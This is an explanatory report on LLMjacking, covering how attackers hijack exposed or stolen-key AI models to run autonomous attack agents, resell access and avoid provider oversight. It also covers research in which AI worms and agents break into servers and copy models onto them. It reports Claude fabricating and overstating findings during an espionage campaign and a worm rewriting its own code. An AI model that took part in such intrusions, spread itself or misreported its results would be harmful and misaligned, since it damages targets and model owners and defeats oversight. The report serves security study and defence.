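# Symantec's October 2026 discovery of an AI attack agent that runs on hijacked models

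## What was found, and how an AI model can be hijacked

On 21 October 2026 the Threat Hunter Team at Symantec, a cybersecurity company, described an attack program that runs on other people's AI. The program is an agent, which means it repeatedly prompts a large language model (LLM, an AI system that reads text and produces text, including plans, code and requests to use tools) for its next step, carries out that step with its own tools and reports the result back. Its operators built it to find LLMs that strangers can use over the internet and to use those models to direct break-ins. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that its tasks included scanning for targets, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials and installing cryptominers, software that uses a computer's processing power to earn cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000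 actions without a person approving any of them. Symantec learned this from a decoy, a server posing as an unprotected AI service. In summer 2026 the operators sent the decoy their full instructions, expecting a working model. The decoy recorded the instructions and ran none of the attacker's tools.

The attackers' agent takes over other people's models, not their agents. Some news coverage gave the wrong impression. For example, the summary line of *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it as "recruiting other agents". The distinction matters because a model on its own cannot break into anything. It only receives and returns text, and the program that sent it the text determines whether anything happens next.

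### What an attacker can take over

Programs reach a model at its endpoint, the network address where it accepts requests. If the software there doesn't check for permission, anyone on the internet can use the model, and security researchers call it exposed. A model is hijacked when someone uses it without the owner's consent. This practice is called LLMjacking, whether the intruder uses stolen passwords and keys or an unprotected endpoint. According to *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026), the agent Symantec discovered targets self-hosted model servers, AI gateways, hastily set up internal test systems, and MCP servers. What an intruder gains varies a good deal between these targets.

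A self-hosted model runs on its owner's hardware. The best-studied case is Ollama, a free program that lets people run downloadable models at home or at work. After installation, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, according to *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys. Ollama has no login by default, and Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) build their own decoy around this in *OllamaDrama*. Markovic's description of such servers as "left open by default" is therefore only partly right for Ollama. An owner who changes the setting to reach the model from a second computer may also have let in everyone else. A stranger can then list the models on the server and send them requests, according to *Revisiting and Expanding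 the IPv6 Periphery* (2026), a survey of devices at the edges of networks. Ollama's interface also has commands for downloading and deleting models.

Over 293 days of scanning, SentinelLABS and Censys saw 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. An attacker could use fewer than that on a given day, because 36% of them appeared only once. About 23,000 servers produced most of the sightings. Elzer and colleagues cite a figure of nearly 20,000 from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. The two figures measure different things, but both suggest a steady supply of about 20,000 servers, plus many more that are reachable only intermittently.

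Commercial models have public endpoints, but each request must carry an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. The provider bills that customer by the number of tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words) that pass through. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense, so attackers look for keys where developers leave them, such as in settings files accidentally exposed on a web server.

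An AI gateway is a server that passes an organisation's requests on to several models and holds the keys for them. Employees then don't need their own provider keys, and the organisation can track its spending in one place. An attacker who finds an open gateway can send requests through it, using the keys it attaches, and may be able to steal the keys by breaking into the gateway. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that within 36 hours, attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway program, and targeting the databases where it stores providers' keys.

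Unlike the other items on Markovic's list, an MCP server need not contain a model. It uses the Model Context Protocol to connect a model to outside tools and data. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, describes such servers as bridges to internal file systems and databases, and warns that an intruder could move from them to systems unrelated to AI. An exposed MCP server mainly gives an attacker a way into its owner's files, and the attacker still needs a model to do the planning.

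### Why one scanner finds so many of them

Most of these systems accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced for its own models. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* calls it the industry standard, and Ollama supports it alongside its own format. Developers like this because they can switch models without rewriting their software. Attackers benefit too, because a scanner can send the same short request, asking which models are available, to a very large number of addresses and keep those that reply with a list, without knowing in advance which product each one runs. Markovic extends the point to MCP servers, but this slightly oversimplifies, since they use their own protocol and a scanner has to add a second kind of request. That is a small addition, and Kaspersky mentions probes of this kind.

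An exposed AI server can be found within hours. Kaspersky describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a researcher disguised a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, as a powerful private AI server. Shodan listed it within three hours, and an hour later it began receiving requests that tested what it could do. Over the following month it received more than 113,000 requests, 23% of them aimed at finding or exploiting AI systems. In the final week alone, it logged 175 attempts to hijack the model. By the third week, one of the scanning tools had started sending simple abstract questions to check whether the replies came from a live model or were canned.

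Such a decoy is called a honeypot, a system that researchers set up to attract attackers and record what they do. It has no legitimate users, so every visit is suspicious. Elzer and colleagues at the Technical University of Denmark built one that imitates Ollama with no model behind it. It returns correctly formatted replies, and its more elaborate version can do simple sums and repeat a phrase on request. When a visitor asks for a model that is supposedly not yet in memory, it adds a delay of 52 to 54 seconds, about the time a real machine needs to load one.

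They ran four copies from 29 June to 20 September 2026, the same summer that Symantec's decoy caught the agent, and logged 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most of the interactions were automated searches for models. One address sent 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of the total, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

### How an agent uses a model

The same kind of program does much ordinary work. Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its website is down. The agent's program sends the model the goal, in plain language, and a set of tool definitions, which describe the actions the program can perform. Here, those actions are fetching a web page, checking whether a service is running, and reading a log file. In the first step, the model requests the home page, and the program tries to fetch it, gets an error message about an unreachable database, and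 sends that message back. In the second step, the model requests the database's status, and the program finds that the database has stopped. In the third, the model requests the last lines of the database's log, which contain an error about a full disk. The model then requests no further tool and answers that the disk filled up and stopped the database, which ends the loop.

The program performed every action, from the computer it ran on and with its own permissions. The model never connected to the website or opened the log.

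The loop also makes long-running agents expensive, which matters for hijacking. The model's server usually keeps no memory of earlier requests, so at every step the program resends the goal, the tool definitions and the results so far. If the opening material takes up P tokens and each step adds r more, n steps send nP + r·n(n−1)/2 tokens in total. As an illustration, with 5,000 tokens of opening material and 500 more per step, three steps send 16,500 tokens and a hundred steps send almost three million. Real bills grow more slowly than this because programs can trim the history and providers often discount repeated text. Sysdig examined an attack tool that makes hundreds of model calls per attack, and pointed out that an open Ollama server sets no usage quota and doesn't charge for use.

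Because the program resends everything, it can also switch models halfway through a job. If one endpoint disappears, it can send the accumulated history to another. Resending everything explains how a honeypot could collect so much from a single visitor. An agent that mistakes a honeypot for a model sends it the goal, the rules and the complete list of tools, because a real model would need them.

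### The model's owner and the target

The loop works the same way when an attacker replaces the broken website with a list of computers to rob and the log reader with tools for breaking in. The hijacked model does the planning, while the attacker's own program scans and breaks into other people's machines. Symantec's researchers, whom Poireault quotes, make the same distinction and call the model "a reasoning engine".

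An attack of this kind therefore harms both the model's owner, who loses processing time or money, and the target, which loses data or control of its computers. The two may be unconnected, and the owner may never learn that there was a target. *Proof Over Prediction*, the AI-security company Zenity's account of what its own sensors recorded, confirms that attackers have used exposed AI endpoints against real third parties without the endpoint owners' knowledge. In one incident the attacker had set up Strix, an autonomous agent made for security testing, on the hijacked infrastructure.

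The evidence is divided in the same way between the model's owner and the target. An owner who logs requests could read the plan of the attack but would see little of its effects. The target's records contain connections and commands, which look much the same whether a person or a model chose them. Sophos similarly observes that AI assistance is invisible in the monitoring data from many incidents. A honeypot that poses as a model receives the requests an owner would, so it can capture an agent's instructions, while an investigation at the target usually cannot.

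The owner of a model server is sometimes also the target. Attackers tried to run code and install cryptominers on the Danish decoys themselves. SentinelLABS worries most about servers where the model has its own tools, since a stranger might use them on the owner's systems. It found that 48% of the Ollama servers it observed advertise tool calling. This means that the model can request tools, but other software has to carry out the requests, and many of these servers may have no such software. An attacker who brings his own tools doesn't need that software on the server, only a model that can request tools.

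### What the attacker gains

Symantec names three advantages of using other people's models, the most obvious being that the owner pays. An attacker who hijacks a self-hosted model uses the owner's processing time and electricity, while one who uses a stolen key or an open gateway leaves the owner with a bill for tokens. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts victims' losses from fraudulent cloud charges in the hundreds of thousands.

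Hijacking a model also helps attackers hide their identity from whoever runs it. Commercial providers normally require an email address and a means of payment to open an account, and investigators can trace both. Requests made with a stolen key lead back to the customer it was stolen from. Anyone can use an open server without giving a name, and its owner sees at most a network address, which an attacker can change. Hijacking does less to hide attackers from the target, because their program still has to connect to the target from somewhere.

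Finally, the operators have no account of their own for a provider to ban. Large providers look for abuse and close the accounts behind it. If the attacker is using a stolen key, the provider can cancel it, but this disrupts service for the paying customer, and the attacker moves on to the next key. With a self-hosted model, there may be no provider involved. The company that released the model cannot see what people do with their copies, and SentinelLABS notes that security teams often have no legal or contractual way to reach a server in a private home.

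The models an attacker can use this freely tend to be weaker. The most common models on the servers that SentinelLABS observed had between 8 and 14 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model, and a rough measure of its size), far fewer than the leading commercial models have. Of the compressed formats it recorded, 72% were 4-bit, which lets a model run on modest hardware but makes it somewhat less accurate. An attacker who wants a stronger model to plan the attack has to get hold of a key or a gateway, and even then the provider may notice and the model may refuse.

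## The trade in stolen access to AI models, 2024 to 2026

The strongest models are available only through customer accounts and keys, and thieves were stealing this access about two years before Symantec's decoy caught the agent. On 6 May 2024, *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) described a break-in that Sysdig's researchers had observed. Brucato's team coined the title word by analogy with cryptojacking, in which intruders use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

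The intruders broke into a web server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building web applications, and copied the cloud credentials they found there. They used these to enter the victim's cloud account and tried to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Cloud providers rent out AI models alongside storage and computing power, so a stolen login can give access to an expensive model even if the account's owner has never used one. Providers keep the models switched off until a customer requests them, but they often approve the request automatically. Brucato calls this step a speed bump and warns against treating it as a security measure.

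The intruders had a script that could test stolen credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They used these tests only to find out what each credential allowed, how large its quota was, and whether the owner kept a record of prompts, not to get useful text from the models. Sysdig also found traces of OAI Reverse Proxy, a free program that works roughly like a company's AI gateway. A reseller's customers send their requests to the proxy, which attaches a key from its pool, so they never see the keys. Sysdig took this as a sign that the intruders meant to sell access, although it did not observe a sale.

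Sysdig's widely repeated figure of $46,000 a day was a worst-case calculation. Claude 2, a model of that time, cost $0.008 per thousand tokens sent to it and $0.024 per thousand it produced, an average of $0.016. Amazon's limit was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region, and Sysdig assumed that the intruders would use four regions to the limit all day:

500 × $0.016 × 60 × 24 × 4 = $46,080

The average assumes that equal amounts of text are sent to the model and received from it. An agent sends much more than it receives, so the same number of tokens would have cost closer to half as much. The news site CyberInsider reported that Sysdig raised its estimate later in 2024 to more than $100,000 a day because newer models cost more.

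Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, published in September 2024, reported that requests from intruders had risen tenfold in July. According to CyberInsider, most of the prompts were for role-playing, and many of the intruders were in countries under sanctions, such as Russia, where the big AI companies restrict access. Few of the requests had much to do with hacking, so the early demand came largely from people who wanted entertainment at someone else's expense, or a service they couldn't buy where they lived.

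### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that strangers were using its customers' API keys to make images that its rules prohibit. The keys belonged to several companies, some of them in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* (2025) concedes that the company doesn't know exactly how the thieves obtained all of the keys. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) says that some credentials came from public places online, where customers had accidentally left them.

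Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, according to Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139 and divides its members into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and supplied it to customers, often at several price levels; and users. Customers got a simple program for making images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and a proxy that sent their requests to Microsoft's servers with a stolen key attached. They needed no account or programming skill. The sellers also gave them detailed instructions for producing forbidden material.

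Microsoft alleges that the group's customers made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. But three of the users it sued, who it says were in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, don't appear to have made anything that broke its content rules. They may have wanted cheap access. The proxy in the complaint has the same name as the one in Sysdig's report. Anyone can download the program, so the shared name doesn't show that the two groups are connected, but it suggests that a reseller in 2024 could start with ready-made software.

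The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on, and unsealed the filings in January 2025. Members of the group then speculated in their chat channels about whom Microsoft had identified, and some published the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others emailed the lawyers to blame fellow members. One of these emails described a proxy with more than 3,500 users. Such an accusation is weak evidence, but it is one of the few indications of how many customers such a service might have.

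On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, who it believes live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. Microsoft argues that the quarrels in the chat channels show a powerful deterrent effect. The quarrels show that members were frightened, but it is much less clear whether people outside the group were deterred, since researchers found another reseller operating later that year.

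### From stolen keys to open servers

Storm-2139 depended on stolen keys. The newer reseller also looked for servers that didn't require one. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes findings from a honeypot that the two ran at Pillar Security, an AI-security company, to imitate common mistakes in setting up AI systems. The mistakes attackers looked for included Ollama servers with no login, unprotected MCP servers, test systems with public addresses, and customer-service chatbots with no usage limit.

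In 40 days between December 2025 and January 2026, the honeypot recorded 35,000 attack sessions. Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 a day, which fits 36 days, but the average over 40 days is 875. The sessions came from several groups. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a campaign that was looking for MCP servers, probably to reach their owners' files and databases. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between that campaign and the reseller, so the session total is a poor measure of the size of the resale business.

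The business had three stages. First, automated scanners and public search engines such as Shodan produced lists of exposed models. A computer tied to the reseller then checked the servers on those lists. It tested whether each server accepted dummy keys, requested a list of available models, and rated the quality of the replies. Finally, a marketplace calling itself "The Unified LLM API Gateway" sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on Discord and Telegram, two chat services, and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency. Its servers were in the Netherlands at a "bulletproof" hosting company, meaning one that tolerates customers other hosts would remove.

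It is less certain that different people did the scanning, checking and selling. Cohen and Fogel's shorter overview describes three interconnected actors, but their full report attributes the entire operation to one, who uses the alias "Hecker". Because the checks usually came two to eight hours after a public scan, Cohen and Fogel infer that the reseller either read the search engines' results or ran its own scanners, though the timing alone doesn't show which.

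The honeypot could not record a sale either, so the evidence for resale comes from the marketplace and from the technical links between it and the computer that did the checking. Pillar calls the operation the first LLMjacking campaign that anyone has publicly attributed, though Microsoft had named alleged sellers eleven months earlier. The campaign's systematic search for exposed models to resell was new.

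Open Ollama servers couldn't have supplied everything on the marketplace's list, because a reseller needs a stolen key or an open gateway to sell access to Claude or Gemini. GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, detected scans for such gateways.

GreyNoise's Ollama honeypots recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Some came from a campaign that tried to make the servers contact outside addresses. GreyNoise thinks security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind it, because they used a standard research technique. Two network addresses accounted for 80,469 of the sessions, or 88%, in eleven days starting on 28 December. These sessions covered more than 70 model endpoints for products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and used both OpenAI's and Google's request formats. The messages were harmless, such as a greeting or a question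 about the number of US states. An answer could help identify the model behind the server, and such messages were unlikely to set off an alarm.

One of those two addresses, which sent 30,514 of the sessions, is also the one Cohen and Fogel tie to the marketplace. Two companies with separate honeypots caught the same visitor, which makes Pillar's account of the checking stage more credible but also means that adding their totals would count some activity twice. GreyNoise draws a somewhat different conclusion about the motive. Both addresses had a history of trying to exploit more than 200 known software flaws, and GreyNoise expects the list of working servers to be used for later break-ins, though the same list could also be useful to the marketplace.

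### How many open servers there are

The best-known measure of the supply is a count of about 175,000 Ollama servers by SentinelLABS and Censys, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in January 2026. The count is cumulative, and the 13% of servers that appeared more than 100 times accounted for 76% of the 7.23 million sightings. SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 servers in the count that were capable, actively running models and online 87% of the time on average. A reseller would value these most, since paying customers expect a reliable service.

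China had the largest share of the servers, a little over 30%. Using one classification method, SentinelLABS placed 56% of the servers on telecom companies' networks, which include home internet connections, and could not classify the networks of another 19%. At least 201 servers ran with standard instructions that remove a model's safety limits. There may be more, because the researchers could see only the instructions that servers returned when queried.

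The count leaves out gateways, MCP servers and every model server other than Ollama, so the total supply is larger. The Danish researchers cite a more recent figure from Shodan, but Shodan is a different search engine with its own methods, so comparing the two figures can't show whether the supply is growing.

### Who pays for the discount

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, published the fullest account of what this costs victims in a joint report on 2 November 2026. Mandiant had investigated several cases that year at banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. Fraudulent charges in individual incidents passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone cut off the intruders, according to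 *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026).

These daily charges, which appeared on real accounts, match Sysdig's later estimate from 2024 and are more than double its first. They are probably not typical, because companies tend to call in Mandiant when something has gone badly wrong. A provider may also later cancel part of a fraudulent bill. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* overstates the evidence in warning of six-figure bills within six minutes. The passages it quotes from Google give no such figure, and Google's own wording is "in a matter of hours".

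Speed is a large part of the problem. A cryptominer can only use the computing power of the machines it runs on, so its costs build up gradually. Someone with a working key can send requests as fast as the provider will accept them. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 17 a second. Even an owner who checks the bill daily would find out far too late.

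In several incidents the intruders switched on AI services that the organisation had never used, as Brucato had warned they could, so the victims had no reason to be watching for AI charges. The intruders often got in with credentials that developers had left in public GitHub repositories, or by taking over an employee's active session. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 already had keys to a victim's models, and tried to create more keys and activate further services. It quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges. Another intruder signed victims up for pay-as-you-go contracts and chose the premium models. This intruder kept creating and deleting temporary accounts to get around usage limits, while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the activity was costing.

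Google's investigators also found that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run "LLM Mixers", Google's name for proxies that combine many stolen keys, measure each customer's use and hide where requests come from. In one investigation, two groups worked together in this way. This is better evidence of specialisation than Pillar's, because Pillar could not establish how many people it was watching.

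One mixer sold unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, while one victim company was charged almost $1 million. The reseller would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to take in that much. An honest business couldn't offer such terms for long, but a thief can because his costs don't rise with his customers' use, at least until the victim notices and he has to find another key. He can therefore welcome heavy users, and few customers use as many tokens as an agent that runs day and night.

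Google expects criminals to increasingly favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking, Muncaster reports. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, worries about the bills but also told Sugue that securing models would protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". Google has already seen a step towards such attacks. According to TechRadar, an intruder offering stolen models under a new brand name also installed a hidden program that used a model to work out how to carry out its instructions and then ran the commands itself.

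## From stolen access to attack tools, November 2025 to June 2026

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and spent the next ten days mapping the operation behind it. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), is the first detailed account of a model doing most of the work in a series of break-ins. It describes a group that, without hijacking any models, tried to get into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

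### What Claude did and what people decided

The group built a program that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude Code, which used scanners, password crackers and similar tools through MCP servers. Most of these tools were freely available security software, and the group's own code mainly connected them to the model. The group also lied to Claude about who was asking and why.

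Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests but doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work, so the figure is rough. Its two worked examples are more informative. In the first, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and, once a person had approved, breaking in. The person spent two to ten minutes. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours copying a database and sorting the contents by their value to a spy, while a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and deciding which data to take.

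People also chose the targets, decided when to move from scanning to attacking, and decided whether to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network. Anthropic's shorter summary of the case estimates perhaps four to six such decisions per campaign. A day after publishing the summary, Anthropic corrected its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak. Claude made thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second, which is still faster than anyone can type.

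Claude's errors limited what the group gained. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time the agent had saved. Anthropic, referring to the models of autumn 2025, called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

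The group used accounts with Anthropic, so every request passed through the company's systems. This let Anthropic follow the attacks, warn organisations and ban the accounts, though it couldn't see whether the group was also using other companies' models. An operator who uses a stranger's open server avoids this kind of oversight.

### Three visitors to Zenity's decoys

By March 2026 some people were trying this. *Bring Your Own Agent* (Zenity Labs, 2026) describes three cases. Its introduction dates them between March and May, but all three took place on 19 and 20 March.

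In the most serious case, on 20 March, someone sent an open Ollama endpoint a 140,000-character message containing the full instructions of Strix, a well-known agent for penetration testing. Penetration testers break into a system to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. The instructions were to work without asking for approval and to expect at least 2,000 steps. The operator then named an established French auction site as the target. Zenity blocked the attempt before the agent could complete anything. Repeated commands to try again suggest that a person was watching and steering.

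The size of that message helps explain the appeal of a free model. At about four characters per token, the opening material is 35,000 tokens long. An agent that resends it at each of 2,000 steps sends 70 million tokens, not counting any results.

The Strix instructions also included a claim that the operator had permission for the test. The claim is little evidence of whether the operator was legitimate, since honest testers use Strix too. But a professional would be unlikely to send details of a client's weaknesses through a stranger's server.

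A day earlier, a different visitor had connected a desktop chat program to an open Ollama endpoint. The visitor asked which models were available, then sent the definitions of 150 tools from HexStrike AI, a free MCP server that lets a model operate security software. The tools had many uses, including network scanning, password guessing and attacks on cloud systems. The visitor named no target, and Zenity concludes that somebody was setting up and testing the combination. The list shows what the visitor had installed but is weak evidence of any plans, because a chat program connected to HexStrike could send the same definitions with a harmless greeting.

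Also on 19 March, someone connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a decoy LiteLLM gateway. Zenity had set the gateway to accept a placeholder key, a mistake that real owners often make. Its 18 requests carried instructions for analysing website code, along with text meant to stop the model from objecting. The messages in them were only greetings and similar tests.

Any program can claim to be Codex, so Zenity ran Codex against its own servers and found that its requests had the same structure as the visitor's. The visitor's requests also contained a GitHub user name, which led Zenity to an anonymous programmer who is probably the operator. Taking a website's code apart isn't a break-in, and the visitor may only have wanted to use a model for free.

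None of these operators completed an attack, and a decoy that only poses as a model could not have recorded one. Strix was presumably running outside the hijacked infrastructure, because the detailed account shows an outside program sending requests to the decoy's model. Zenity's overview, however, describes Strix as running on that infrastructure.

Such cases were also rare. The overview reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts across all of Zenity's decoys, and almost 3,000 exploitation attempts in one campaign to steal the keys that LiteLLM gateways hold. Other visitors used the decoys' models for their own work. One group had run out of paid credit and was using a decoy as a backup for a system of five cooperating agents.

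### An intrusion in May and a tool in June

Sysdig recorded an intrusion from the target's side on 10 May 2026. Clark (2026), its director of threat research, describes the intrusion in *AI agent at the wheel*. The intruder got in through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a web browser, and copied two cloud credentials. The intruder used these to fetch a stored login key, which opened a second machine that controls access to an internal network. In eight short sessions there, lasting less than two minutes in total, the intruder copied an internal database. Clark says the intrusion took under an hour, but his timeline runs from 18:23 to 19:32, which is 69 minutes.

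Speed shows only that the attack was automated. Clark asks whether somebody wrote the commands beforehand or a model composed them during the attack, and he gives four signs of a model:

- A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", stood among the commands.
- The commands shortened their output and put dividers in it, which helps a program that has to read the results and decide what to do next.
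- Later commands reused a password and file locations that had appeared in earlier output.
- The intruder requested tables by name from a database that nothing on the machine identified. One of the names doesn't exist in the application that the others suggest.

The table names are weaker evidence than Clark suggests. The intruder requested a list of the tables eight seconds before the first copy and could have taken the names from it. Clark concedes that a careful programmer could produce some of the other signs too. Together, the signs still make an agent the most likely explanation for what happened after the break-in, and Clark claims no more than that. He doesn't say whose system it was or which model the agent used, so the case isn't evidence that the agent ran on a hijacked model.

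Clark thinks agents reduce the time and money needed for such intrusions more than they expand what attackers can do. An attacker who relies on scripts has to spend time programming for each new kind of target, whereas an agent's operator pays mainly for the use of a model. Hijacking removes that cost.

A month later, Sysdig saw an attack tool's requests to a model. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that on 12 June someone connected the tool to an open Ollama server that Sysdig was able to monitor. The first session lasted about eight and a half hours, and the tool returned for three more on 14 June, always from home or small-business internet connections in India. Sysdig learned how the tool worked from the instructions in its requests.

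The tool works through a job in stages, each with its own instructions. The model identifies the target's software, matches it with published weaknesses, drafts code to test them and picks login details out of stolen files. The search for login details was the most frequent request, made well over a hundred times. In one version of the stage that controls the others, the model may only make proposals, and conventional code checks whether an attempt has worked. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had described the problem of a model inventing successes, which this check would catch.

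The tool requested at least seven models by name. Three were commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which an Ollama server cannot supply. Clark infers that the operator replaced a paid service with a free one.

Its targets were all on private networks. On 12 June they were made-up practice applications on a test range, and on 14 June they were at addresses like those that Hack The Box, a training service for security testers, uses for its exercises. The tool's author kept adding and rewriting stages during the first day, and used the full set from the start of the second visit. The author was using someone else's server without permission. Clark's title refers to attackers, but he concedes that the tool's purpose is unclear and could be legitimate.

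### A worm that brings its own model

Meanwhile, researchers were testing agents that break into a machine and then run a model on it. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of break-in methods, so fixing the flaws they exploit stops them. This worm uses a model to work out a method for each machine it targets.

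The model was a freely downloadable model from 2025 that fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it can install the model there and also use it to plan for copies of the worm on weaker machines. Such a worm doesn't need an account with an AI company or an endpoint that somebody left open.

The test network had 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and imitations of small connected devices. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm correctly identified an average of 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. The paper also gives 73.8% as the share of the network the worm took over, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches the number of machines taken over divided by the number of weaknesses identified. The worm needed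 about five days to reach half the network. Guan and colleagues point out that it is slower than traditional worms because it makes hundreds of model calls for each target.

Only 44% of individual attempts to gain control succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable method but written faulty code. New copies of the worm compensated by retrying machines that earlier copies had failed to take over. A few times, the worm also rewrote its own code after a failure, so the researchers couldn't rely on its logs and checked the machines directly to confirm how far it had spread.

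They also tested the worm on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm had access to public documents about the flaws, and some of these documents explained how to exploit them, so it did not have to discover any flaw itself. It succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A company that takes weeks to install a security update would be vulnerable to such an attack.

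The worm is independent because it can install its model on the machines it captures, but the main runs left this feature out. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all their simulated networks, so every copy of the worm sent its requests to a shared pool. In a separate test, installing the model on a captured machine worked in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool did not increase the number of machines the worm reached, but accept that it may have made the worm appear to spread faster than it would for an attacker who starts with a single GPU.

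The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside appraisal, therefore finds the experiment to be stronger evidence that the worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. The paper adds that familiar defenses, such as dividing a network into separate parts and cancelling stolen credentials, would still block the worm's paths. The research team has withheld the model's name and the worm's code, and is working with the University of Toronto on a way for vetted researchers to request access.

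### From 6% to 81% in Palisade's tests

A month before the worm paper, Palisade Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a related experiment in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Each agent had to break into a vulnerable web server, copy a model and the program that runs the agent onto that server, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

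Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 81%. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Counting refusals as failures lowers GPT-5.4's rate to 15%, because it refused in 46 of 82 runs, and Opus 4.6's to just over 72%, because it refused in 4 of 40.

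The Claude models did not copy themselves, because the agents had no access to their weights, or parameters. They installed one of the freely available Qwen models instead. Qwen models running as agents did copy themselves. The results for each stage show where the improvement came from:

| Model directing the agent | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control of the server | New copy answered requests |
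|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

Opus 4 already broke into the server every time, so the rise from 6% to 81% came entirely from the later steps of moving about 119 gigabytes of data and getting the model to run. The rise therefore reflects progress in installing software. The targets were too easy to show whether the Claude models had become better at breaking in. Attackers who find an open endpoint skip the steps where Opus 4 usually failed, because the owner has already installed the model and keeps it running.

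Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could continue the attack. In a single demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread without human help to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped it. In a related laboratory test where the agents had to launch the next attack themselves, the larger Qwen model produced a working copy in only 2 of 32 runs.

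### What separates a test network from the internet

Both teams tested their agents under easy conditions. Every target on the worm's network had at least one weakness the worm could exploit, the network had no internal barriers, and the researchers installed no antivirus or other active defences. Palisade gave its agents the target's address. Each of its servers had one simple flaw and stored login details where an intruder who exploited that flaw would find them, which real web applications rarely do. On the internet, an agent has to find weak machines among many sound ones, and its failed attempts may set off alarms.

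An agent that copies a model also needs victims with powerful GPUs, and Air and colleagues expect finding them to be the main bottleneck. An attacker with a hijacked model can target any kind of computer because the planning happens elsewhere, but must find another endpoint if the hijacked one is closed.

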